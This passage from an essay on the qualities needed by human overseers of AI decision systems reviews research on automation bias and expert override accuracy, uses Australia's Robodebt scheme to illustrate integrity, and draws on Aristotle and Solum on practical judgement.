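*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial than the mammography study, in which pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to their detriment in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate when it erred was 10%, close to what Rosbach and colleagues found. The overall figure is low more because the system was accurate than because the pathologists were vigilant. Still, 10% is far below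 what the mammography results would lead one to expect.

The difference may come partly from how easily people can check an output. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, users defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. Timing may matter too. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI erred, but that some were swayed, particularly when its output appeared early and with little help in interpreting it.

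### Knowledge of AI

An agency might hope to get the same benefit by teaching its caseworkers about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how such knowledge relates to reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

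Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. Participants at the bottom of the index had a 20% probability of switching their answer after AI advice. The probability rose to 25% as AI background increased, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. If that is right, a short introductory course could make a sceptical caseworker more likely to defer to the AI.

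The survey does not establish that, because it compared different people and did not train anyone. It also included few experts, as only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. And since the recommendations were randomly right or wrong, participants who rarely switched could have been rejecting good advice as well as bad.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where students learn about AI and military decision-making. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds, compared with 23% for the public. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing.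 This information made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more appropriately, and suggest that their education may be the reason. But in the practice rounds, without advice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, about what guessing would achieve. Someone who can do the task has less reason to change their answer, so the cadets' steadiness may have come as much from skill at recognising aircraft as from knowledge of AI.

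### Training and faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

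The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. A 20-hour course evidently did not make these physicians immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without the course. The comparison group also received good advice on every case, so some of the difference may reflect help the other group lacked rather than harm from the errors.

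In a further trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an aid that physicians saw while making the decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The case-specific warning thus improved the performance of physicians who already had general training, but it also made them partly dependent on three more AI systems.

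Training can also expose trainees to the system's errors. The EDPS recommends including examples of incorrect outputs and how to respond to them, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. Sterz and colleagues expect people who have seen a system's errors in training to recognise them more easily at work, but also report that training has had inconsistent effects when used to improve oversight.

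Newer research does not yet settle whether exposing students to plausible-sounding errors protects them later. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions a randomised trial in which Teng and colleagues exposed 111 pre-clinical students to such errors, but the trial was designed to measure how susceptible the students were to misinformation.

Airport security offers a model of continuous training. In Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes, the software occasionally inserts a fictional threat, such as a weapon, into the X-ray images that a screener is checking. The screener learns at once whether they caught it. A benefits agency could add files with known errors to its caseworkers' queue. It would have to give feedback on correct outputs too, because caseworkers corrected only for missed errors may learn to override too often.

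### When the system outperforms the expert

Overseers who can do the system's task at least as well as the system in at least some cases are becoming less common. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), working with AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but the combination did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

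*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports results in enough detail to apply the break-even condition. In the study, 46 physicians answered 736 dermatology questions in total, first alone and then after seeing an answer with cited sources from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%).

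The physicians ended up with the correct answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, a hit rate of about 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, a false override rate of about 10%. CORA gave seven correct answers for each wrong one, so the break-even rate was *h*/7, or just under 5%. As overseers, the physicians introduced more errors than they removed. However, they were answering multiple-choice questions and could not examine a patient or ask about anything the question left out.

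Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that this pattern is general, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They rely partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining humans and AI improved results where the humans alone were better than the AI, but worsened results where the AI alone was better. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. If they are right, the experience that helps a radiologist resist a wrong suggestion may also lead them to reject correct ones.

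By the essay's own account, most of the evidence comes from simulations, and two of its authors have financial interests in medical AI. The conclusion also depends on what the human does. If an overseer solves the same problem from the same information as a more accurate system, most of their disagreements with it will be mistakes. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task" and could at most judge at a "meta level" whether the computer's decisions were acceptable.

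Expertise may also decline with disuse. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which relying on AI reduces the practice and feedback people need to remain able to oversee it. They cite a study suggesting that endoscopists lost skill after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. A deployer that wants overseers to keep their knowledge of the field would have to let them decide some cases without the system and accept that they may decide those cases less well.

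### Inputs, scope, legality and unusual circumstances

An overseer can still contribute by checking things other than the system's reasoning. In the grant case, the caseworker might ask four questions:

- Are the inputs right? The bank record shows R1,000 but not that it was a loan.
- Is the case within the system's scope? A model that learned from people with monthly wages may say little about someone who sells vegetables for cash.
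- Is the decision lawful? The High Court declared South Africa's bank check unconstitutional, and a caseworker who added up the deposits again would have reached the same total as the system.
- Is there something unusual about the applicant? The EDPS mentions hardship that no document records.

For these questions, the caseworker needs information that the system lacks, such as a loan agreement, a court ruling or the applicant's own account. They don't have to be better than the system at predicting income, but they need to know enough about the system to realise that the information is missing. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will pass unusual cases to a human by itself, because it may have no means of recognising them.

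Checks of this kind could reduce false overrides, because the caseworker intervenes only for a specific reason. Suppose 200 of the 500 errors come from wrong inputs, and the caseworker corrects 150 of these but also misreads and overrides 40 correct decisions. The hit rate is only 0.3, but 500 − 150 + 40 = 390 errors remain, the same number as for overseer A in the table, who caught twice as many errors.

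The evidence on whether people can do this in practice is mixed. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5% of its responses. In one, AMIE stated that a heart scan showed an abnormality that the scan report did not explicitly mention. A cardiologist can discover this by comparing the response with the report, without being better than AMIE at diagnosis. The researchers found that cardiologists identified the hallucinations most of the time, and that the combination of cardiologist and AMIE produced fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% figure is based on what the cardiologists reported, so it may omit hallucinations they missed.

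Checking sources was informative but less reliable in the CORA study. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they believed the answer. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

Physicians were misled mostly by wrong answers that seemed well supported. When they had been right alone and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. This happened even though every physician had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's. An overseer who checks the evidence therefore needs to know the field well enough to tell whether a source settles the case.

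Evidence on legality and fairness is less encouraging. The EDPS summarises a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending received recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system designed to reduce bias, and others used one without that feature. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. People who work in hiring or lending can thus fail to correct for discrimination even when well placed to notice it. A monitor who compares results across many applicants may have a better chance of correcting for it.

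None of these experiments tested caseworkers who could phone an applicant or ask for a document. The policy scholar Ben Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so, partly because such evidence is lacking. For now, a standard for benefits caseworkers could reasonably require them to know the benefit rules, the data the system receives and the errors it commonly makes, and to practise on files where the decisive fact is missing.

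Such checks take more effort than accepting the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so required extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. A caseworker may likewise skip a phone call even when they know it would establish whether the R1,000 was a loan.

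## Integrity: keeping to the duties of the role under pressure

Two caseworkers with the same training and queue may treat a doubtful R1,000 deposit differently. Both know that a phone call would establish where the money came from, but only one makes the call when the office is busy and nobody is checking. That caseworker shows integrity, the first quality on Levitina's list. For an overseer, integrity can mean the disposition to act on the duties and commitments of the role under pressure and when unobserved. Most philosophers define integrity without mentioning a role, and some of their definitions would fit people whom no agency should appoint as overseers.

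### Philosophical accounts

One tradition, drawing on Harry Frankfurt, treats integrity as wholeness. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he described how people overcome such divisions by deciding which desires to stand behind. On this view, a caseworker who is tempted to skip the call but fully identifies with the wish to review properly has an integrated self, and so does a colleague who wholeheartedly wants to clear the queue.

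Bernard Williams tied integrity to a person's deepest commitments. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he describes George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post, so utilitarianism seems to require him to accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's convictions as one more item in a calculation, when his actions should flow from them. Managers can similarly tell a caseworker who won't sign refusals unread that somebody less careful will sign them anyway. Williams's objection helps explain why this argument doesn't settle what the caseworker should do.

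Williams put no moral limit on the commitments a person of integrity could hold. In *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976), he denied that integrity is a virtue in the way generosity is, because it supplies no motive of its own. A person shows integrity by acting on whatever motives are most deeply theirs. A caseworker might sincerely believe that people who claim grants are cheats, refuse them with a clear conscience, and be willing to give up a promotion rather than approve a doubtful case. Such a fanatic would have integrity on both Frankfurt's and Williams's accounts.

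Cheshire Calhoun, in *Standing for Something* (1995), argued that such accounts make integrity too private. In her view, people with integrity stand for their best judgement before others who are also trying to work out what is worth doing. Hiding a view, or abandoning it under pressure or for a reward, would normally be a failure of integrity. This account suits oversight better because other people rely on the overseer's judgement and may need to contest it. It also counts against most fanatics, who do not take other people's objections seriously. But an overseer who argued openly that only churchgoers deserve benefits, listened to every reply and remained unconvinced could still meet Calhoun's standard.

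Some philosophers deny that fanatics have integrity, because they require a person's commitments to be morally acceptable. In *Integrity* (1989), Mark Halfon required the person to have formed a moral outlook consistently and with care for the evidence and the relevant moral considerations. Elizabeth Ashford went further in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000), proposing an "objective integrity" that depends on grasping one's real moral obligations. The fanatic fails Ashford's test, but an agency that applied it would have to decide which moral views are correct, even though two caseworkers who disagree about how generous the welfare system should be can both review files well.

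An official role partly removes the need for that decision because it comes with its own duties. The caseworker must examine the case, decide it on grounds the law allows, record truthfully what was done, and report when proper review is impossible. It is enough that the caseworker keeps these duties when doing so requires sacrifice, even if they are not the deepest commitments of the caseworker's life.

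The overseer's duties have to come from the law and the purpose of oversight. If they came from a manager's current wishes, integrity would just be obedience. The purpose must also be acceptable, since nobody would praise an official for faithfully checking a persecuting government's arrest lists. Under the AI Act, as Levitina notes, oversight exists primarily to mitigate risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the role has a moral aim.

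### Honesty, conscientiousness, courage and obedience

Integrity in this role requires more than honesty, which concerns what people tell others or conceal from them. A caseworker who admits to having opened no files all week is honest but lacks integrity. Conscientiousness makes careful review more likely, but an orderly official can also send out unlawful notices on time. The integrity tests that some employers use in hiring often ask about theft and rule-breaking, which is an even narrower focus.

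Courage matters when an overseer has something to fear, but integrity also matters when they could skip a file without consequences for themselves and without anyone finding out. Obedience usually leads to the same conduct as integrity, because most instructions in a decent agency are lawful. They require different conduct when an instruction conflicts with a duty of the role.

### A quota, a false record and a private conviction

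Suppose a caseworker has an eight-hour shift and a quota of 120 files, which leaves four minutes per file. If a real review takes 15 minutes, the caseworker can complete only 32. However good the caseworker's character is, the other 88 will get no meaningful review, and that is not a failure of integrity. But signing all 120 would hide the problem from the only people who could fix it. Integrity therefore requires the caseworker to mark the 88 as unreviewed and tell the manager why, and perhaps to prioritize the files where an error would do the most harm.

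The manager may punish the caseworker for this. Levitina proposes whistleblower protections and safeguards against retaliation for overseers who challenge a system or report its failures. Without them, a deployer would in effect be expecting overseers to show exceptional courage.

A second caseworker records reviews that never took place. This would be wrong even if every output were correct, because the agency would believe it had a safeguard that it lacked, and could present solely automated decisions to a regulator as human ones. A kind motive doesn't justify falsifying records either. A caseworker who invents a phone call to approve a deserving applicant's grant sooner has helped one person but made every other record less trustworthy.

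The third case is an overseer who overrides lawful refusals because they believe the state owes everyone an income. They may be sincere, brave and willing to lose the job, which would meet Williams's account of integrity. If they give their real reasons openly, they may also meet Calhoun's. They fail the definition tied to the role, because the agency gave them the override to correct errors and they use it to replace the benefit rules with their own. They could instead object publicly, ask for other work or resign.

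The line is harder to draw when the conviction concerns the law. A South African caseworker might have believed that the bank check was unconstitutional before Judge Twala ruled that it was. Questioning the legality of an output is part of the overseer's job. A caseworker with integrity would have recorded the doubt and referred the case to a superior with the authority to resolve it. Inventing a reason for each override would have hidden the legal question.

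### How Robodebt produced its debts

Robodebt tested these duties at every level of two Australian government departments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, gives the fullest account. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) includes the Commission's preface and overview.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which administered welfare payments, had long compared the income that recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It manually reviewed the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

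Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The government planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years. Recipients now had to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes for work done five years earlier, even though the DHS website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not respond or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as their fortnightly income, although the law based entitlement on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

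To see how this creates a debt, take a shop assistant who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaging gives

13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight

Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The system would then calculate an overpayment of

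0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$2,600, although the shop assistant owes nothing. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, raising the demand to A$2,860.

Answering the letter did not always prevent averaging. Some recipients confirmed the annual figure because it was true, without any warning that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

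### What caseworkers could see

An officer who had done the manual reviews would have known that an annual total does not show when someone earned the money. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland until July 2017, saw the system's flaws firsthand, according to The Canberra Times. Taylor warned that the government was "stealing" from the most vulnerable, and retired after no one acted on the warnings. Taylor showed integrity under the definition tied to the role, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

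*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. It adds that several anonymous public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the public service. In *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023), frontline staff claim that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. Those submissions are anonymous and date from years after the government abandoned averaging, so with hindsight staff may remember being more certain than they were.

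An officer could see that individual debts were wrong without knowing that the whole method lacked a legal basis. The tribunal that heard recipients' appeals did not publish its first-level decisions, including those that rejected averaging. Compliance officers also struggled with the online system themselves, and managers told them to send recipients back to it. DHS had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to discourage calls, although a call could have explained a discrepancy.

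### What senior officials knew

Senior officials had much better information. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which shared responsibility for the proposal, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the change would need legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

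Public criticism grew in late 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which independently investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. DSS obtained new in-house advice that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", with no statute or case to support it. At first, DSS gave the Ombudsman only this advice. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, DSS produced the 2014 opinion but said DHS had since changed the process to let recipients correct the data, although the plan had always included that opportunity. In its April 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted the scheme's rules as consistent with the law, and ministers and officials then cited the report as proof of this.

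Tribunal members continued to set debts aside. DHS complied in those individual cases but otherwise ignored the decisions. In August 2018, an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in draft that averaging was not permissible, but the departments did not have the draft finalised or act on it. The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, after the Solicitor-General confirmed that such income could not prove a debt by itself.

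Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal foundation. The Royal Commission also called the departments' legal teams "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). The lawyers' position resembles an overseer's because both must tell an organisation when something it wants to do is wrong.

### Later findings on individuals

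The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which initially declined to investigate them (The New Daily, June 2024). The NACC began an investigation in April 2025 and, according to its media release, published the results on 11 March 2026. *Operation Myrtleford* (NACC, 2026) concludes that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, did not.

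One of the two was Mark Withnell, General Manager, Business Integrity at DHS. The investigation found that Withnell told DSS officers in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. The investigation was not satisfied that he meant to mislead Cabinet's spending committee, because colleagues may have persuaded him by then that no legislation was necessary.

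The other was Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, who left the 2014 legal advice out of the first response to the Ombudsman. She later made three claims she knew were misleading: that DHS had adjusted its use of averaging, that DSS had therefore dropped its demand for legislation, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

The two inquiries differ on how this began. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed in early 2015 that the proposal no longer relied on averaging or no longer needed legislation. The anti-corruption investigation accepted that DHS's assurances had persuaded Wilson. If that finding is right, Wilson was first deceived, then failed to check whether DHS kept its word, and finally defended the scheme to the Ombudsman instead of disclosing what had happened. It would probably be more useful for agencies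 to watch for this kind of lapse in integrity than for officials who set out to break the law.

Neither official will be referred for prosecution. The investigation made its findings on the balance of probabilities, and the law bars prosecutors from using what the two officials admitted to investigators.

SBS reports that a separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found 12 breaches of the public service's code of conduct by Kathryn Campbell and 13 by Renée Leon, who had each headed DHS. According to The New Daily (2024), Campbell's breaches included failing to seek legal advice, responding inadequately to whistleblowers' complaints and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny.

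Campbell was also among the four whom the anti-corruption investigation cleared. The results are compatible because the investigators examined only specific events and looked for conduct such as dishonesty or the use of office for an improper purpose. They agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but distinguished serious maladministration from corruption. A standard for overseers that excluded only the corrupt would therefore be too low. Someone who never lies but fails to ask an obvious legal question has not kept to the duties of the role, unless they knew too little law to see the question. That was a real possibility at DHS, where the investigators found "profound ignorance of social security law" in the compliance branch.

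### Targets and intentions

The EDPS blames management's targets for employees' unfitting intentions. It assumes that those employees had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system's output. If they did, Robodebt resembles the quota case.

The Royal Commission's account fits that picture only in part. DHS designed the online system to reduce human involvement and, preferably, to remove it. When a recipient never answered and the system averaged their income automatically, there may have been no reviewer whose intentions could go wrong. The EDPS's description applies better to the staff who remained in the process, including the many temporary workers DHS brought in when the online system failed.

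Targets also affected people far above the caseworkers. Karen Harfield, a general manager at DHS, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, 2022). The National Anti-Corruption Commission lists a rushed timetable and a senior manager's unreasonable pressure on staff among the main causes of Withnell's conduct. It accepts that these circumstances may lessen his moral culpability, but still holds him responsible for deliberately misleading colleagues. There is a wider dispute about whether incentives explain such failures better than character does.

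An integrity standard that applied only to caseworkers would have missed the officials who withheld the legal advice. It would also have done little for Taylor, who had no manager willing to act on the warnings. The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations include processes that require managers to review and respond to frontline feedback, a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and regular training for government lawyers on protecting their integrity and independence. They would also let the Public Service Commissioner investigate former agency heads, but they include no character test for officials.

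## Prudence and sound moral judgement: knowing when to override

A caseworker with integrity fulfils the duties of the role, but those duties do not determine the right decision in every case. A caseworker who examines each case honestly could still confirm a refusal that nobody who wrote the benefit rules would have wanted, or override one that should have stood. Levitina's list of attributes therefore also includes prudence and sound moral judgement. Prudence here means practical wisdom, the disposition to judge well what a particular case requires, including when not to intervene. Sound moral judgement is the same ability applied to moral reasons, so one standard can cover both.

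### Practical wisdom in Aristotle

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* gives the classical account of practical wisdom, describing it as a reasoned and true capacity to act with regard to human goods. One English translation of *Book 6* calls it "prudence", a word that now often suggests caution, which Aristotle's concept does not favour. A cautious caseworker does whatever is least likely to cause trouble, which means confirming refusals in an office that punishes overrides. If the office has just lost a court case, caution may instead mean overriding anything doubtful or sending every file to a manager.

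Cleverness is the ability to find the means to any goal, good or bad. A caseworker who wants a shorter queue and works out which wording discourages appeals is clever. Aristotle held that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because bad character distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at. If he is right, an agency cannot test judgement without also assessing character.

Aristotle separates practical wisdom from technical skill by comparing deliberate mistakes with unintended ones. In a craft, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who can't help it. A programmer who plants a bug, for example, may be an excellent programmer. But a deliberate mistake is worse when it comes to practical wisdom, so a caseworker who knowingly makes an unjust decision has judged worse than one who makes it by accident.

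Practical wisdom also takes experience. Aristotle observed that young people can be good at mathematics but have not lived long enough to know the particular facts on which action depends. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less useful to a patient than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Similarly, a caseworker may know that the agency can disregard unusual payments but fail to recognise one on a bank statement.

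### A correct refusal

Suppose a country pays a rent benefit of €400 a month to people who receive no more than €1,000 in income that month. A cleaner with two children earns €900, which the employer pays on the first of each month. When 1 September falls on a Sunday, the employer pays on Friday 30 August instead. The cleaner has now received €1,800 in August, and the system recommends refusal. Anyone the agency refuses must reapply and wait three months, so the cleaner would lose

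4 × 400 = €1,600

because a payment came two days early. The landlord has warned that the family will face eviction if the rent is late.

The system has correctly added up real deposits and applied a lawful limit. But the statute also allows the agency to disregard a payment if counting it would cause hardship out of proportion to the limit's purpose. A good decision under that clause depends on seeing what matters in the case, weighing reasons the rules leave open, and acting at the right time.

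The caseworker must first notice that two equal deposits 29 days apart look like an early payday, not a pay rise. Even someone who reasons very well would not see that there was a question to consider if they missed this.

The caseworker then has to weigh the reasons for and against an override, because the clause contains no formula. The cleaner's earnings have not changed and the family may lose its home, but a fixed monthly limit is easy to apply and treats people with the same deposits alike. The reasoning matters as well as the answer. Aristotle did not count reaching the right conclusion from a false premise as good deliberation. A caseworker who approves the benefit because the cleaner seems respectable decides this case correctly, but may refuse a less polite applicant with the same payslips.

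Aristotle endorsed the saying that people should deliberate slowly but act quickly once they have decided. A caseworker who follows it would approve the benefit after seeing a payslip but before the eviction. Aristotle also distinguished understanding, which only judges, from practical wisdom, which issues commands. A caseworker who sees the hardship, regrets it and signs the refusal anyway has understood the case without acting wisely.

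### Solum's wise judge

The legal philosopher Lawrence Solum has developed Aristotle's ideas into a theory of judging, which is the closest existing model of a wise decision-maker bound by rules. His *Natural Justice* (2006) begins with faults that almost nobody would accept in a judge, such as corruption, cowardice, bad temper, laziness, stupidity and foolishness. Each has a matching virtue. Solum's *Virtue Jurisprudence* (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004) distinguishes stupidity from foolishness. A foolish judge may be very clever and know the law, yet be unable to tell which rules matter in a case and which are only marginally relevant. Overseers with full technical expertise can likewise have poor judgement.

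Solum also requires judges to have the virtue of justice, which he understands as lawfulness rather than as doing what is fair, all things considered. If judges ruled by their own views of fairness, the result would depend on who heard the case, and nobody could rely on the law when making plans. He illustrates this with a dispute over a vacant plot called Greenacre, which Ben has bought but where Alice has planted a garden. One judge might think it fair to protect Ben's reliance on property law. Another might favour Alice because Ben left good land unused. A third might regard the property system as unjust and give the plot to Carla, who needs it most.

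Solum's solution is to separate the question of what is fair from that of whose opinion about fairness should count. People disagree about what is fair, so they need a public answer that binds everyone, and laws and settled social norms provide it. A lawful judge internalises these norms. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who thinks the €1,000 limit is too low must still apply it.

Lawfulness alone, however, would make a judge rigid. *Book 5* of Aristotle's *Ethics* explains that laws are general and some cases do not fit them. Equity means correcting the law in such a case by deciding as the legislator would have if present. Aristotle compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

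A judge could call any personal preference equity. Solum guards against this in three ways. Judges may correct a rule only where its wording fails to serve the rule's purpose, and not because they dislike that purpose. They must respect the law enough not to look for ways around it. They also need practical wisdom to see which facts bear on the purpose. An outsider can check only the first of these safeguards from a written decision. The other two are qualities of the judge, so they offer no protection if the judge lacks them.

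Asking what the legislator would have said can also lead to wishful thinking. Parliament may have known about early paydays and preferred a crude limit that is cheap to administer. A caseworker should look for evidence, such as an exception for a similar payment, before assuming that Parliament overlooked the problem.

In a discussion recorded in Catholic University of America's *The Judicial Virtues*, Solum describes two opposite dangers. Judges without lawfulness can become tyrants who impose their own view of what the law should be, while judges who are "too lawful" apply a rule's wording to cases its purpose does not cover. The constitutional scholar Jamal Greene replied by stressing humility, the opposite of self-certainty. Greene was speaking of American constitutional law, where the texts are vague and judges can call on the force of the state. Caseworkers apply more precise rules,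 but they can also be certain of a judgement that is wrong.

Judges usually hear both sides, give public reasons and have secure jobs, while a caseworker works from one file, has a few minutes to decide and answers to a manager. This is a reason to give overseers less room for equity than Solum gives judges, and to let them refer difficult cases to someone more senior.

### Three reviewers and the end of discretion

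A rule-follower would compare €1,800 with €1,000 and confirm the decision to refuse the cleaner. This would overlook the hardship clause, which is as much part of the law as the limit, even though the decision looks lawful.

A reviewer guided only by compassion would approve the benefit on hearing about the eviction, which is the right result for the cleaner. But suppose the next applicant is a technician who earns €1,800 every month and also faces eviction. The reviewer would approve that application too, because the distress is the same. The limit exists to exclude people with the technician's income, so the reviewer would in effect have abolished it for anyone in enough distress.

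A prudent reviewer would ask the cleaner for a payslip, confirm that the second deposit was September's wages, and disregard it for August. The reviewer would record the reason and make the decision before the rent was due. The technician's refusal would stand, though the reviewer might direct the family to emergency housing help. The reviewer would also report the payday problem, because the system will treat everyone on that pay schedule the same way, and most of them may never reach a careful reviewer.

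The reviewer should not use the cleaner's average income over the year, €900 a month, because the rent benefit has a monthly test. Robodebt made a similar mistake by using averages in place of the fortnightly test required by law. The hardship clause allows the reviewer to leave out a payment, but not to invent a new way of measuring income.

The right course would change if the statute had no hardship clause. If it limited "income for the month", a reviewer could reasonably argue that September's wages were not income for August, and should refer the point to someone with authority over the agency's interpretation. If it expressly counted every payment on the day it arrived, with no exceptions, the caseworker could not approve the benefit, even though a court might still find the rule unlawful. The caseworker could delay the refusal if the procedure allowed it, explain how to appeal, and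 tell superiors about the harm.

### The dispute over moral expertise

Requiring sound moral judgement assumes that some people are better at moral questions than others. An influential view in mid-twentieth-century philosophy was that nobody is a moral expert, least of all moral philosophers. Peter Singer attacked this view in *Moral Experts*, a short article he recalls publishing in 1972 while teaching at Oxford (Singer, 2024).

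Singer argued that reaching a sound moral conclusion takes information, clear concepts, valid reasoning and alertness to one's own bias. People with practice in moral argument and time to think should therefore get it right more often than people with neither. Singer was defending philosophers, but by the same reasoning a trained caseworker with 15 minutes for a file should judge better than an untrained one with four. The argument is weaker on bias, because experiments published in 2011 and 2012 cast doubt on whether philosophers are less prone to it than other people.

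Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, reached the opposite conclusion but rejected four common arguments for it: that philosophers disagree too much, that nobody can identify the experts, that morality is not objective enough for expertise, and that ordinary people don't follow experts' moral advice. Archard instead argues that philosophers ultimately base even elaborate theories on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use. Philosophers may be better at working out a full set of moral judgements, but Archard thinks autonomy and democracy are reasons for other people not to defer to them.

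Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejects the argument from common sense. A theory can start from beliefs that everyone shares without everyone being able to develop it equally well, just as most people can count without being able to prove theorems. Jakob Lohmar adds that there are strong moral reasons to try to identify moral experts, but Keith Dowding argues against giving people authority because they supposedly know better what is moral. Dowding describes a more modest view, held by many sceptics, that expertise lies in giving considered responses to new problems.

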